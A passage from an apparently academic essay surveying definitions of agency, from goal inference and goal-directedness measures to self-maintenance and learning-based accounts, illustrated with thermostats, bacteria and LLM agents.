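Russell and Norvig also put the standard outside the agent, but for a different reason. To define when an agent acts well, they considered asking the agent how happy it is with its own performance. They rejected this because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves. Humans, for example, are notorious for deciding after they fail to get something that they never wanted it. Russell and Norvig therefore insist on a performance measure that an outside authority imposes.

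The thermostat whose sensor is in the sun has the same problem without self-deception, since it registers success while the far side of the room is cold.

An outside measure can also be wrong. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it picks up. It could score well by dumping the dirt on the floor and picking it up again. They advise designers to measure what they want in the environment, such as a clean floor, rather than how they think the agent should behave.

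But judging how well a system performs differs from predicting what it will do. A weak chess program scores badly because it loses most of its games, but assuming that it is trying to win may still predict its moves better than anything else. A house that stays at 20°C through a mild May scores perfectly on temperature even if nothing in it controls the temperature. Russell and Norvig give a good reason for an assessor not to rely on an agent's internal measure, but this does not show that the agent can do without one.

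### Why behaviour alone does not fix a goal

Behaviour alone gives an observer no basis for ascribing one goal to a system rather than another. The simplest proof comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a system's behaviour the reward it might be maximising. If the reward is always zero, every policy earns the highest possible total, so every policy is optimal, including a thermostat's and a random number generator's. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* traces this result to papers by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng from around 2000.

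Excluding the zero reward is not enough. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed why in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They split a system into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy, so that the policy is $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees only $\pi$. Now define an anti-planner $-p$, which does with any reward what $p$ would do with the opposite reward:

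$$(-p)(R) = p(-R)$$

If the anti-planner receives the reversed reward, the two minus signs cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

An observer could describe a thermostat as liking rooms to be near 20°C and acting competently to keep them there, or as hating that temperature and always picking the action it likes least. Both descriptions predict the same behavior in every situation, so further observation can't show which is correct.

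Preferring the simpler description doesn't help either, since two minus signs barely lengthen a description. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs $\pi$, and a perfectly rational planner that is rewarded just for doing whatever $\pi$ does. Both are about as simple as any description that fits. For a person, the description we would think correct, with real preferences and real mistakes, is probably more complicated.

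It is tempting to dismiss the anti-planner as a trick of notation. But the same problem arises in ordinary cases. Take the earlier heating controller whose power equals the shortfall, $u = 20 - T$. It settles at 19.5°C when it is 10°C outside, so it seems to aim at 20°C and miss. Now suppose the reward is

$$-(20 - T)^2 - 20u^2$$

where the second term is a fuel cost that rises with the square of the power. Since $T = T_{\text{out}} + 20u$, this reward is highest when $40(20 - T) - 40u = 0$, which means $u = 20 - T$. The controller is then perfect in any weather the heater can handle. Its behaviour cannot tell us whether it is a clumsy device that aims only at 20°C or a flawless one that also aims to save fuel. We have the same difficulty with a smoker, who may want to smoke or may want to stop and keep failing.

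Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what counts as rational, and that these cannot be learned from any amount of observation.

### Comparing agents with devices

One response is to write the observer's assumptions down and calculate what follows from them. *Agents and Devices* does this by comparing two kinds of description. A device description gives the output for each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions towards it. The observer starts with even odds, and Bayes' rule then gives

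$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions gave to the observed actions, averaged over all the goals considered, and $M_d$ is the same for the device descriptions.

Laurent Orseau and his co-authors tested this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could react only to the square in front of them and their own last move, which gives 24 possible situations. Each agent had one of the balloons as its goal. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would have been enough, the odds were almost 100,000 to 1, because the blue balloon was so hard to reach that even a poor route was strong evidence of a goal. The test classified both running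 in circles and following walls as device behaviour.

In another run, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, turned around before reaching it and went to the green one. *Agents and Devices* scores each kind of description by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to these moves, so a lower score means a better fit. Describing the triangle as an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, as a device 64.5, and as an agent that could switch goals 30.3. An observer would therefore have called the triangle a device unless they had considered that an agent could switch goals.

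The observer's computing power matters too. With unlimited computing time, an observer can describe any agent as a device by writing a program that contains the goal and works out the best action. This makes the description longer by only a fixed number of bits, however long the behaviour continues, so the agent description can never have more than a fixed advantage. *Agents and Devices* suggests penalising device descriptions for computing time as well. But the planning in agent descriptions would still go unpenalised, and everything might then look like an agent. The paper suggests correcting this by penalising agent descriptions too, for example by counting the length of the goal twice. This may be sensible, but it makes the classification depend partly on a weight that somebody chose. There is also little evidence on how the method performs outside toy problems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness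 in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and his co-authors tested it only in small gridworlds.

### Every system has some goal

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved that we can describe every system in terms of goals and beliefs. Each description consists of an imagined environment, which the system acts as if it inhabits, and a success signal that may occur at any step. A description is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of succeeding at least once.

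Some permissible descriptions are trivial. For example, we can imagine a world in which a thermostat can no longer succeed once it departs from its normal behaviour, which makes that behaviour the only optimal one. We can construct a similar description for every deterministic system, so an observer cannot identify agents by checking whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some goal.

The success signal is not one of the system's inputs, so a system can act perfectly without ever finding out whether it has succeeded. This conflicts with the claim that an agent must compute success from its senses. The lack of a signal also affects which beliefs an observer can ascribe to the system. Suppose that on the first step a system has a 90% chance of succeeding and entering room X, and otherwise fails and enters room Y. It cannot tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring success in X, and action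 B would bring success in Y. The system should choose B even though it is probably in X, because in X it has already succeeded and nothing it does matters. An observer who inferred its beliefs from this choice might conclude that it was sure of being in Y. McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding rule for updating beliefs "value-laden filtering", because it assumes that success has not happened yet.

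They admit that they cannot yet say which permissible descriptions are better, and suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and computation. Such limits can change what counts as optimal. A driver who needs the second exit on a motorway, but can never remember whether he has passed the first, will leave too early if he always exits and miss his exit if he never does. If he tosses a coin at each exit to decide whether to take it, he succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do. His random behaviour looks purposeless unless we take his limited memory into account.

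### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

Even if every system has some goal, an observer can still ask how much a particular goal helps predict its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

The calculation starts with a utility function $U$, a success measure that the observer hypothesises. For each level of average utility that the system could attain, the observer finds the most random policy that attains it. These policies assume nothing about the system except the goal and a level of competence. The observer then picks the one that best predicts the system's actual policy $\pi$, and compares it with a blind guess:

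$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{inputs}) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions, $n_D$ is the number of options in decision $D$, and $\pi'$ ranges over the most random policies.

Take a faulty thermostat that picks the better of its two options, on or off, 90% of the time, whether the room is warm or cold. The best predictor is the policy that also picks the better option 90% of the time. A blind guess gives each option a probability of one half, which costs 1 bit per decision. The better predictor costs

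$$H(0.9) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

so the thermostat scores $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make this 0.37. Their own example is a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time.

| How often it picks the better option | Score in bits | Score with natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
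| 90% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

Scores add up over decisions, so ten decisions by the faulty thermostat give 5.3 bits, or odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of the goal over blind chance.

MEG handles the zero reward well. If every outcome is equally good, the most random policy does as well as any other, so the only available prediction is a blind guess and the score is zero. However, MEG does not distinguish the planner from the anti-planner. A thermostat that picks the worse option 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits, the same as one that picks the better option 90% of the time, because doing that badly by accident is just as unlikely as doing that well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative score to systems that do worse than chance.

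Because the score measures evidence, it depends on how hard the goal is, and an optimal system with an easy goal can score lower than one with a hard goal. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a windy grid to a goal region without falling off a cliff. When the researchers widened the goal region from one square to four, the score of an optimal policy dropped from 37.8 to 18.9 because doing well required less careful steering.

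The paper also proves a theorem which implies that, if a thermostat's switching is related to people's comfort only through the temperature of the room, its score for controlling the temperature is at least as high as its score for controlling comfort. MEG can therefore never favour the hypothesis that such a thermostat aims at comfort over the hypothesis that it aims at a temperature.

A bigger problem is the choice of variables. Every deterministic system gets the maximum score if the utility function is about the system's own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it outputs would be uninformative. A utility function about outcomes in the world can also mislead. Suppose a thermostat's switch is stuck in the "on" position, and heating is the right choice half the time. The switch scores zero for keeping the room near 20°C, as it should, but it scores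 the full 1 bit for making the room as warm as possible, even though few people would say it is trying to do that.

### Changing what the actions do

One way to rule out the jammed switch is to change what it controls. Suppose an electrician rewires the house so that "on" runs a cooler. A system that aimed at warmth and could learn about the rewiring would switch to "off", but the jammed switch stays on. *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and his co-authors, uses this idea to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

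In a blog post on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues illustrate the approach with the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes his grass green. If his grass needed less water, he would probably water it less. They draw this as a causal graph with two layers. The lower layer contains ordinary variables, such as whether the sprinkler is on and how green the grass is. The upper layer contains the mechanism behind each variable. The sprinkler's mechanism is Mr Jones's watering policy, and the grass's mechanism is how it responds to water. An experimenter changes the grass's mechanism and checks whether the watering policy changes. If it does, the sprinkler may be a decision, and the greenness of the grass may be the purpose of that decision.

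On this definition, a thermostat is an agent only together with its designers, and a frozen policy is generally an agent only together with its training process. This is because the designers and the training process can respond to a change only if it comes before they finish. Some policies, however, adapt while they run. A thermostat that detected the room getting colder whenever it switched "on", and then reversed its own rule, would be an agent without its designers.

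Kenton's definition conflicts with the intentional stance. AlphaGo's policy network plays the same moves the day before its engineers freeze it as the day after, and "it wants to win" predicts them equally well on both days. Kenton's definition takes the agent to be the process that fitted the moves to the goal, and the frozen network to be only the product of that process. This is a reasonable way to explain where the network's purpose came from, but the intentional stance is much more useful to someone about to play against the network.

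The causal definition also depends on how someone draws the graph. MacDermott and colleagues object that it does not specify which variables count as mechanisms. They show that essentially the same causal model of their mouse can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and that Kenton's method finds an agent only when they are included. MEG avoids this problem, but it covers only the circumstances in which the observer measured the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by also calculating MEG under interventions, but leave this for later work.

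### Agency relative to a frame

Kenton and his co-authors accept that their verdicts depend on a "frame", meaning the variables in the model. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and fifteen co-authors, extends this to every part of agency. It starts from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's account, in which an agent is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts to reach it. It argues that each of these conditions depends on a choice that the system itself does not determine.

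An example from the physicist Niels Bohr shows that the boundary between an agent and its surroundings can depend on the activity. When a person holds a stick, the stick may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Tracing an action to its source requires a causal model, even though it seems clear that a bird flaps its own wings and a wrecking ball does not move itself. Whether the model shows an agent can depend on which reasonable set of variables is chosen. For example, MacDermott and colleagues say in their post that if Mr Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he could still walk around his garden.

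Goals can also be ascribed trivially. A broken thermostat with a constant output could have the goal of producing that output, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* adds that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Some principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. Similarly, whether a system adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count as adaptation, as Zadeh's remark implied.

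This seems to make agency arbitrary, and Abel and his co-authors do call the choices arbitrary. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* similarly holds that anyone who accepts Dennett's view gives up on objective measurement.

One reply is that a quantity can be relative without being arbitrary. A passenger's speed may be zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track, and people who agree on the frame will agree on the speed. But physics also has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Abel and his co-authors have not yet defined a frame mathematically or given rules for converting between frames, so the comparison with physics is still only an analogy.

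A better reply, which they take from Dennett, is that some frames predict or explain more than others. In the example of the triangle that changed its mind about the balloons, the three kinds of description were three frames, and the probabilities they gave to the triangle's moves ranked them clearly. An observer can insist on calling the triangle a device, but will predict its moves much less well.

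This reply gives no way to choose between frames that predict equally well, such as the clumsy heating controller and the thrifty one. How useful a frame is for prediction also depends on who is predicting. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything humans do from physics alone and would not need the intentional stance. He argued that they would still miss something real: what the many physically different ways of ordering shares from a stockbroker have in common. His argument is stronger for humans and chess programs, whose behaviour has rich patterns of this kind, than for a thermostat, whose behaviour has hardly any.

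Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different difficulty in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). He argued that if observers have predicted a system's behaviour by ascribing a goal to it, that alone gives them no reason to expect the same goal to predict its behaviour in new situations. They also need to know why the behaviour was predictable. jbkjr replied that observers can require their ascriptions to hold in new situations too, but agreed that this takes further assumptions about how the system works inside.

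Suppose one heating controller uses an outdoor sensor, and another uses an indoor sensor and an integrator. Both hold the room at 20°C, so the description "it keeps the room at 20°C" predicts their behaviour equally well. When the heater weakens with wear, only the second controller still gets the room to 20°C. An observer could have predicted this by knowing which controller measured the indoor temperature, but not from their past behaviour alone.

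## The view that an agent's goals must be its own

On a third view of agency, an agent's goals must be its own, so a success measure that somebody else installed does not make a system an agent. Neither heating controller is an agent on this view, however well it holds the temperature, because a householder chose the 20°C target. Knowing which controller measures the indoor temperature helps an observer predict what it will do, but it doesn't change who chose the target.

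People who hold this view have to explain what makes a goal a system's own. Some explain it by how the system keeps itself in existence, and others by what it has learned. The two groups disagree about whether bacteria and machines have goals of their own.

### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) gave the best-known account of agency based on self-maintenance. They found that most existing definitions used words such as "action" and "goal" without explaining them. The definitions shared the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. The three researchers turned this idea into three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

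Individuality requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A robot's parts hold together mechanically, but what the robot is still depends on what its designer or an observer wants from it. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that observers cannot be the source of all individuality, because an observer is also an agent and would need another observer to make it an individual, and so on forever. This regress shows that some agents must be individuals in their own right, but not that all must be, since a person could still confer individuality on a robot.

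Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of what it does. This is hard to define in terms of energy, since a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence also struggle, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in much the same way for almost the whole descent. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry by who changes the conditions of the interaction:

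$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

$S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for $S$ and $E$ are symmetrical, but the equation for $p$ is not, because it describes the agent changing some of the conditions in $Q$ during a period $T$. A diver does this when she pushes off from the rock, after which she falls under gravity.

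Normativity requires the system to regulate its interactions by a norm it generates itself. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from a person's own body, but they aren't actions because the person doesn't regulate them by a norm of their own. It must also be possible for a system to fail to meet a norm. Planets cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, so the law is not a norm for them.

Barandiaran and colleagues test the conditions on five cases, and only the bacterium meets all three.

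| Case | Marks itself off | Source of the interaction | Norm of its own | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits it | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides it towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

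The kitten has a norm for its temperature, since it will die if it gets too cold, but its mother regulates that temperature. Similarly, in an occupied house with a thermostat, the people have a stake in the temperature, but the device controls it.

### What a cell has to lose

A cell has a norm because of the way its chemistry works. Three reactions are enough for a sketch:

$$A \to B + W, \qquad B \to C + M, \qquad C + F \to 2A$$

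$F$ is food from outside, $W$ is waste, and $M$ is a molecule that joins with others of its kind to form a membrane. One turn of this loop uses up one $A$ and one $F$, and produces two $A$, one $W$ and one $M$. The network therefore makes more of itself and also makes the membrane, which keeps the molecules close enough together to react. As the membrane decays, only these reactions replace it.

Suppose that the loop turns at a rate proportional to the food available, $f$, and that the molecules decay at a rate $d$. The amount $a$ of molecule $A$ then roughly follows

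$$\frac{da}{dt} = (kf - d)\,a$$

If $k$ is 0.1 and $d$ is 0.2 per hour, the network grows by about 10% an hour when $f$ is 3 and shrinks by about 10% an hour when $f$ is 1. The threshold between growth and shrinkage is $f = d/k = 2$. This threshold follows from the cell's own reactions, not from a target someone chose, and if $f$ stays below it, the cell will eventually cease to exist. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that success and failure exist for the cell itself, without an observer to judge it. A bacterium acts on a norm of this kind when it changes how its flagella rotate and so spends more time where there is food.

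Self-maintenance alone isn't enough. A fire also keeps itself going as long as it produces heat faster than it loses it, and a tornado sustains its own pattern of winds, but neither can do anything about changes that threaten it. *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* (Stapleton and Froese, 2015) uses the philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo's term "adaptivity" for the ability they lack. An adaptive system detects that it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive and acts to avoid them.

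They use the same idea to explain why a flock of birds is probably not an agent. Simulated birds flock if they avoid collisions, match each other's velocity and stay close to the centre of the group. The flock exists only while they follow these rules, and it has no intermediate condition in which it is doing badly and could act to recover. An ant colony is a better candidate because its food stores and internal temperature can get worse without the colony immediately collapsing.

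The equation predicts when the cell will survive, but it does not explain why survival should count as success. A dying cell follows the laws of chemistry just as a living one does. In a 2024 review of three essays on agency in nature, Moss traces this difficulty to Immanuel Kant, who thought that people could not study organisms without judging them to have purposes, but that this reflected the limits of human understanding. If Kant was right, the cell's purpose comes from an observer rather than from the cell itself.

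Moss also suspects circular reasoning in one of the essays, by the philosopher Samir Okasha. Okasha found that defining an agent as a system with flexible, goal-directed responses does not separate organisms from other such systems, and he thought this was because the definition omits autonomy. But anyone who starts by assuming that agency is whatever sets organisms apart will find that only organisms have it. This objection is weaker against Barandiaran and colleagues, who explicitly allow for agents that are not alive. Their threshold is also a fact about the cell itself, unlike a number set on a dial. Whether it is a norm depends on whether "good for the cell" means only "needed for the cell to continue."

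### Why the thermostat fails

A thermostat fails the individuality condition because someone else assembled it and decided which parts belong to it. The sensor doesn't make or repair the switch, and the switch would stay the same if someone removed the sensor.

The thermostat comes closer to meeting the asymmetry requirement, because turning on the heater changes the conditions under which the room gains and loses heat. However, Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable. This gives some support to the claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency depends on such choices.

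The thermostat fails most clearly on normativity. If the house stays at 5°C all winter, the people suffer and the pipes may burst, but the thermostat is unharmed.

An engineer could try to fix this by powering the thermostat with electricity generated from the room's warmth, so that it would stop working if it let the room get too cold. But anybody could restart it by warming the room, whereas a starved cell has fallen apart. The definition requires a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and would run down in isolation. A thermostat's parts don't depend on each other in this way, however it gets its power.

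In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues argue that regulation must come from the system as a whole. A subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest acts as an external constraint on the agent, even if it is physically inside. On this view, placing a set point inside a machine's casing or an animal's skin does not make it the system's own. A cell needs no part that stores a goal or computes success, because its norm lies in how its processes depend on each other. But organisms do seem to contain fixed subsystems, such as reflexes, which can help the animal while working independently of the rest of it. The paper leaves their status open.

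Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, set a different test, which also tends to exclude simple feedback devices. They require a system to compress its own microscopic details into a few large-scale variables that in turn constrain those details. In a bacterium, for example, the level of a signalling molecule sums up many chemical events and controls the flagella. They also require a lasting gap between how the system works and any fixed description by an observer. Their example closest to a thermostat is the Watt governor, whose spinning arms close a steam valve when an engine runs too fast. It fails the test because the arms act on the valve directly, without compressing any information.

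Horibe and Suzuki's evidence that bacteria have such a gap is weaker than it looks. The gut bacterium *E. coli* reacts to rising temperature by suppressing genes for respiration, since warmth normally means oxygen will soon run out. When experimenters reversed the relationship, the bacteria evolved to weaken this response. Horibe and Suzuki take this as a sign that the response belongs to the organism's own dynamics. But the population changed over generations, and no single bacterium needed to revise anything. A line of thermostats also changes from one model to the next when its makers learn that conditions have changed.

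### Habits that keep themselves going

Barandiaran and colleagues think that brain activity, social habits or loops between sensing and moving might also maintain themselves in the required way. A walker's habit of taking the same route lasts because she keeps taking it.

One computer simulation shows how this could work in a machine. It connects a simple robot's sensors and motors to a medium that makes the robot more likely to repeat what it has done before in similar situations. This tendency fades unless repetition renews it, so a pattern of behaviour can sustain itself, as the cell's reactions do. According to the paper on the simulation, some structures of this kind meet the individuality condition and can adapt to environmental changes in ways that help them persist. If this is right, the individual is the pattern and not the robot, whose body would remain if every pattern died out.

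The author then compares this adaptation with two ways in which bacteria find food. In metabolism-independent chemotaxis, the bacterium swims towards certain chemicals, which tends to help it, but it does so whether or not they are doing it any good. In metabolism-based chemotaxis, the state of its metabolism affects how it swims, so its behaviour is guided by its success in maintaining itself.

The simulation supports the claim that agency does not require living chemistry, but it also suggests that the conditions may be too weak. If a robot fell into a habit of driving in circles, few people would think the habit had an interest in continuing.

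### Language models

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, examined how such models work and judged them by the three conditions:

- Individuality: the model fails, because its own activity does not produce it and does not even directly affect it. Writing a reply leaves the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, as they were.
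- Normativity: the model fails, because it does not generate its own norms or goals.
- Interactional asymmetry: the model partly fails, because it is not the origin and sustained source of its interactions. In an ordinary conversation it waits for somebody to write to it.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. It can carry out purposeful tasks without having a purpose of its own. But they also think that such systems change what human agents can do, and that calling them mere statistical machines hides both their risks and their uses.

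An LLM agent, which runs a language model in a loop with tools, memory and a task, comes closer to meeting the asymmetry condition. It can search, write programs and act on the results for a long time without a new instruction, though somebody still has to start it. Its memory also weakens one reason for denying it individuality, because an agent that reads notes it wrote earlier is affected by its own activity, even if its weights stay the same. But the notes don't produce or repair the system, and an agent that fails at its task remains as intact as one that completes it. Nor does the agent meet the normativity condition. It may set itself subgoals, such as finding a file, but reaching them counts as success only because it serves the task.

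Horibe and Suzuki also deny that LLM agents have goals of their own. They accept that deep-learning systems compress information and that the result constrains what happens next, but they argue that training shapes the systems' whole organisation to fit an objective from outside. This argument assumes that training succeeds. A trained system can have tendencies that its developers neither specified nor wanted, so its workings can differ from the description they had in mind, though this mismatch would still not give the system anything to lose.

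### Ownership through learning

Abel and colleagues refer readers interested in agency to *Defining Agency* and to *Machines, Plants and Animals*, a 1999 paper by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Dretske argues that a system's behaviour is its own when what the system has learned explains it.

An old-fashioned thermostat shows what he had in mind. The curve of its metal strip carries information about the temperature and turns on the heater. But it has this effect only because an engineer, who knew what the curve indicated, connected it to the switch. A jay that eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, vomits and afterwards avoids butterflies with that pattern. The bird's own experience connected seeing the pattern with holding back, because the pattern had gone with being sick.

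On this view, instinctive behavior, like a thermostat's, does not count as pursuing goals of one's own. A plant benefits from opening its flowers at the right time of year, but it does so because of what happened to its ancestors, not because of anything it learned itself.

A heating controller can pass this test if it learns. Suppose it uses the Q-learning rule with the reward $-(20-T)^2$, considers only the immediate reward, and corrects its estimates by half the error each time. At 18°C, turning the heater on brings the room to 19°C, for a reward of −1. Leaving the heater off lets the room cool to 17°C, for a reward of −9. If both estimates start at zero, one trial of each changes them to −0.5 and −4.5. From then on the controller turns the heater on at 18°C because of the results of those two trials. If an electrician had connected a cooler to the same switch, the controller would have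 learned to leave the switch off.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin develops this line of thought in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, arguing that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Some of them also use a model of their environment to search ahead, and Butlin thinks these can act for reasons. In new circumstances, the simple Q-learner can only repeat what has worked, while a system with a model can work out that an action it has never tried would warm the room.

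The two accounts of ownership give different verdicts on several systems.

| System | Ownership through self-maintenance | Ownership through learning |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No |
| Bacterium with an inherited response to food | Yes, if its metabolism guides it | No |
| Jay that has learned to avoid monarchs | Yes | Yes |
| Heating controller that learns from reward | No | Yes |
| New controller with a copy of the learned policy | No | Doubtful |

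Copied policies are awkward for Dretske's account. Engineers could train one controller and load its policy into a thousand others, which would then behave identically. Only the original has learned anything, so only its behaviour has the history Dretske requires. One could reply that the copies inherit that history along with the policy, but then it's unclear why a plant shouldn't inherit its ancestors' history too.

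Learning also gives a system only part of what the view requires. The controller learned how to warm the room, but an engineer chose warmth as its goal. If the goal must be the system's own, as well as the means of reaching it, the controller still falls short. The obvious defence of the controller is that the jay did not choose its goal either, since it did not decide to dislike being sick.

### The argument from origin

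Natural selection gave animals their basic goals. They want food and warmth because ancestors with those wants left more descendants. If a system's goals had to originate with it to make it an agent, no animal would be an agent, including humans. If animals are agents, then having goals that came from outside does not by itself disqualify a machine. Researchers have also evolved reward functions for artificial learners, which makes the parallel with animals closer.

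Breeders selected sheepdogs for their urge to herd, and farmers profit from it, but the urge still seems to belong to the dog. The sheepdog therefore seems to be a counterexample to an argument one could make for separating animals from artifacts, that an animal's goals serve nobody else because natural selection has no purposes, whereas a thermostat serves a householder. Stapleton and Froese object to robots partly because people program them, whether directly or by artificial evolution. If this objection is only about origin, it would count against the sheepdog too.

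Their other objection still holds. A robot does not act to satisfy needs of its own, so its existence does not depend on what it does. This is the best reply to the argument from origin, because it concerns what a system is like now. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that a norm can begin elsewhere, as social norms do, provided that the individual adopts it and is affected in some way by success or failure. They also treat cell-like systems made in a laboratory as possible agents. A working cell built molecule by molecule by a chemist would starve without food just as a natural one does, even though its maker had planned every reaction.

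The reply runs into a problem, though, because many goals don't help the animal pursuing them survive. Pacific salmon die after they spawn, and people on hunger strike deliberately risk their lives. A defender of the account can answer that hunger strikers maintain something else, such as a commitment that is part of who they are. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this, since they hold that agency can also arise at psychological and social levels. But the more things count as self-maintenance, the harder it is to explain why a machine that sticks to its task isn't maintaining itself.

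### Tracing rewards back to thermodynamics

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) applies the idea of a stake to reinforcement learning. Abel and colleagues had complained that the field has a standard model of an environment but none of an agent. Hamidi and Deacon start their answer by asking where rewards come from.

An engineer supplies the reward in an artificial system. Some theories derive an animal's reward from its body's set points, such as a normal temperature, so that whatever brings the body back towards them is rewarding. The set points come from evolution, but Hamidi and Deacon argue that the explanation can't stop there, because evolution works only on things that already maintain and copy themselves. Nor can it stop at DNA, which does nothing without a system that reads it. They conclude that a theory of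 agency has to begin with the thermodynamics of living matter, which must take in energy and materials to stay away from equilibrium, where it would be dead. On this account, an agent needs a body with "skin in the ultimate game", which they loosely describe as beating the second law of thermodynamics. Organisms obey that law, and keep their own order by releasing heat and waste into their surroundings.

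This origin also affects the form that goals take. Bodily variables have lethal limits, so a drive often sets a minimum to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. Hamidi and Deacon point out that such goals can violate the independence axiom, one of the five conditions for expressing a goal as a reward. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible but accepts an average risk of death of at most 1%. One foraging ground offers 10 units of food at a 2% risk, and another offers 4 units at 0.5%, so the animal must prefer the poorer ground. Now suppose a coin toss each day decides whether the animal forages or rests safely without food. The richer ground then offers an average of 5 units at a 1% risk, and the poorer one 2 units at 0.25%, so the animal prefers the richer ground. Mixing both options with the same amount of rest has reversed its preference, which violates the axiom.

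They make a weaker case against the completeness axiom, which requires any two outcomes to be comparable. They note that evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, and that there is no fact about which is better. But completeness concerns the preferences of one agent, and a grasshopper doesn't have to choose whether to be a grasshopper or grass.

Their main conclusion about artificial agents is also conditional. They write that a formal account of the agent needs a thermodynamic basis insofar as the origin of its reward function depends on evolution or homeostasis. That condition holds for animals but not for a heating controller whose reward an engineer specified, so their argument gives no independent reason to deny that the controller is an agent. One would first have to accept that only a reward with a biological kind of origin can ground agency, and the argument from origin puts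 that in doubt.

### What a machine would need

On the learning account, a machine needs only to change its behaviour in response to the results of that behaviour. The heating controller that learns from reward already does this. To act for reasons in Butlin's sense, it would also need a model of the house and a way to search ahead with it.

Self-maintenance is a much more demanding requirement. Horibe and Suzuki suggest that, instead of training systems to minimise an external error, researchers look for systems that satisfy limits arising from their own organisation. These systems would have to run on a substrate where they continue to exist only if they keep that organisation intact. Stapleton and Froese argue that designers can't install a goal of this kind directly. Designers would have to set up parts whose interactions produce a new individual with its own needs, and nobody had done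 this by 2015. Hamidi and Deacon would also require a body that has to use energy and materials to maintain itself.

A simpler substitute, such as threatening to delete an agent that fails, would be another measure of success that somebody else had installed. Suppose an operator gave an LLM agent a bank account and deleted the agent if it failed to earn enough to pay for its computing. The agent's existence would then depend on its success, but the operator could waive the rule or restore a backup, and nothing in the program would decay in the meantime.

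Removing the backup would bring the agent somewhat closer to the cell's position. This is an odd result for the account, because it means engineers could move a machine towards agency by making it more fragile, without improving its ability to pursue anything. A heating controller that destroyed itself whenever the house got too cold would have more to lose than an ordinary one, but it would be no better at keeping the house warm, and the householder would have no more reason to describe it as trying to.

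## The view that agency comes in degrees

The heating controller that destroys itself has something to lose but doesn't learn, and the one that learns from reward has nothing to lose. Mixed cases like these are easier to describe if agency depends on several capacities that systems have to different degrees, with no single condition separating agents from everything else.

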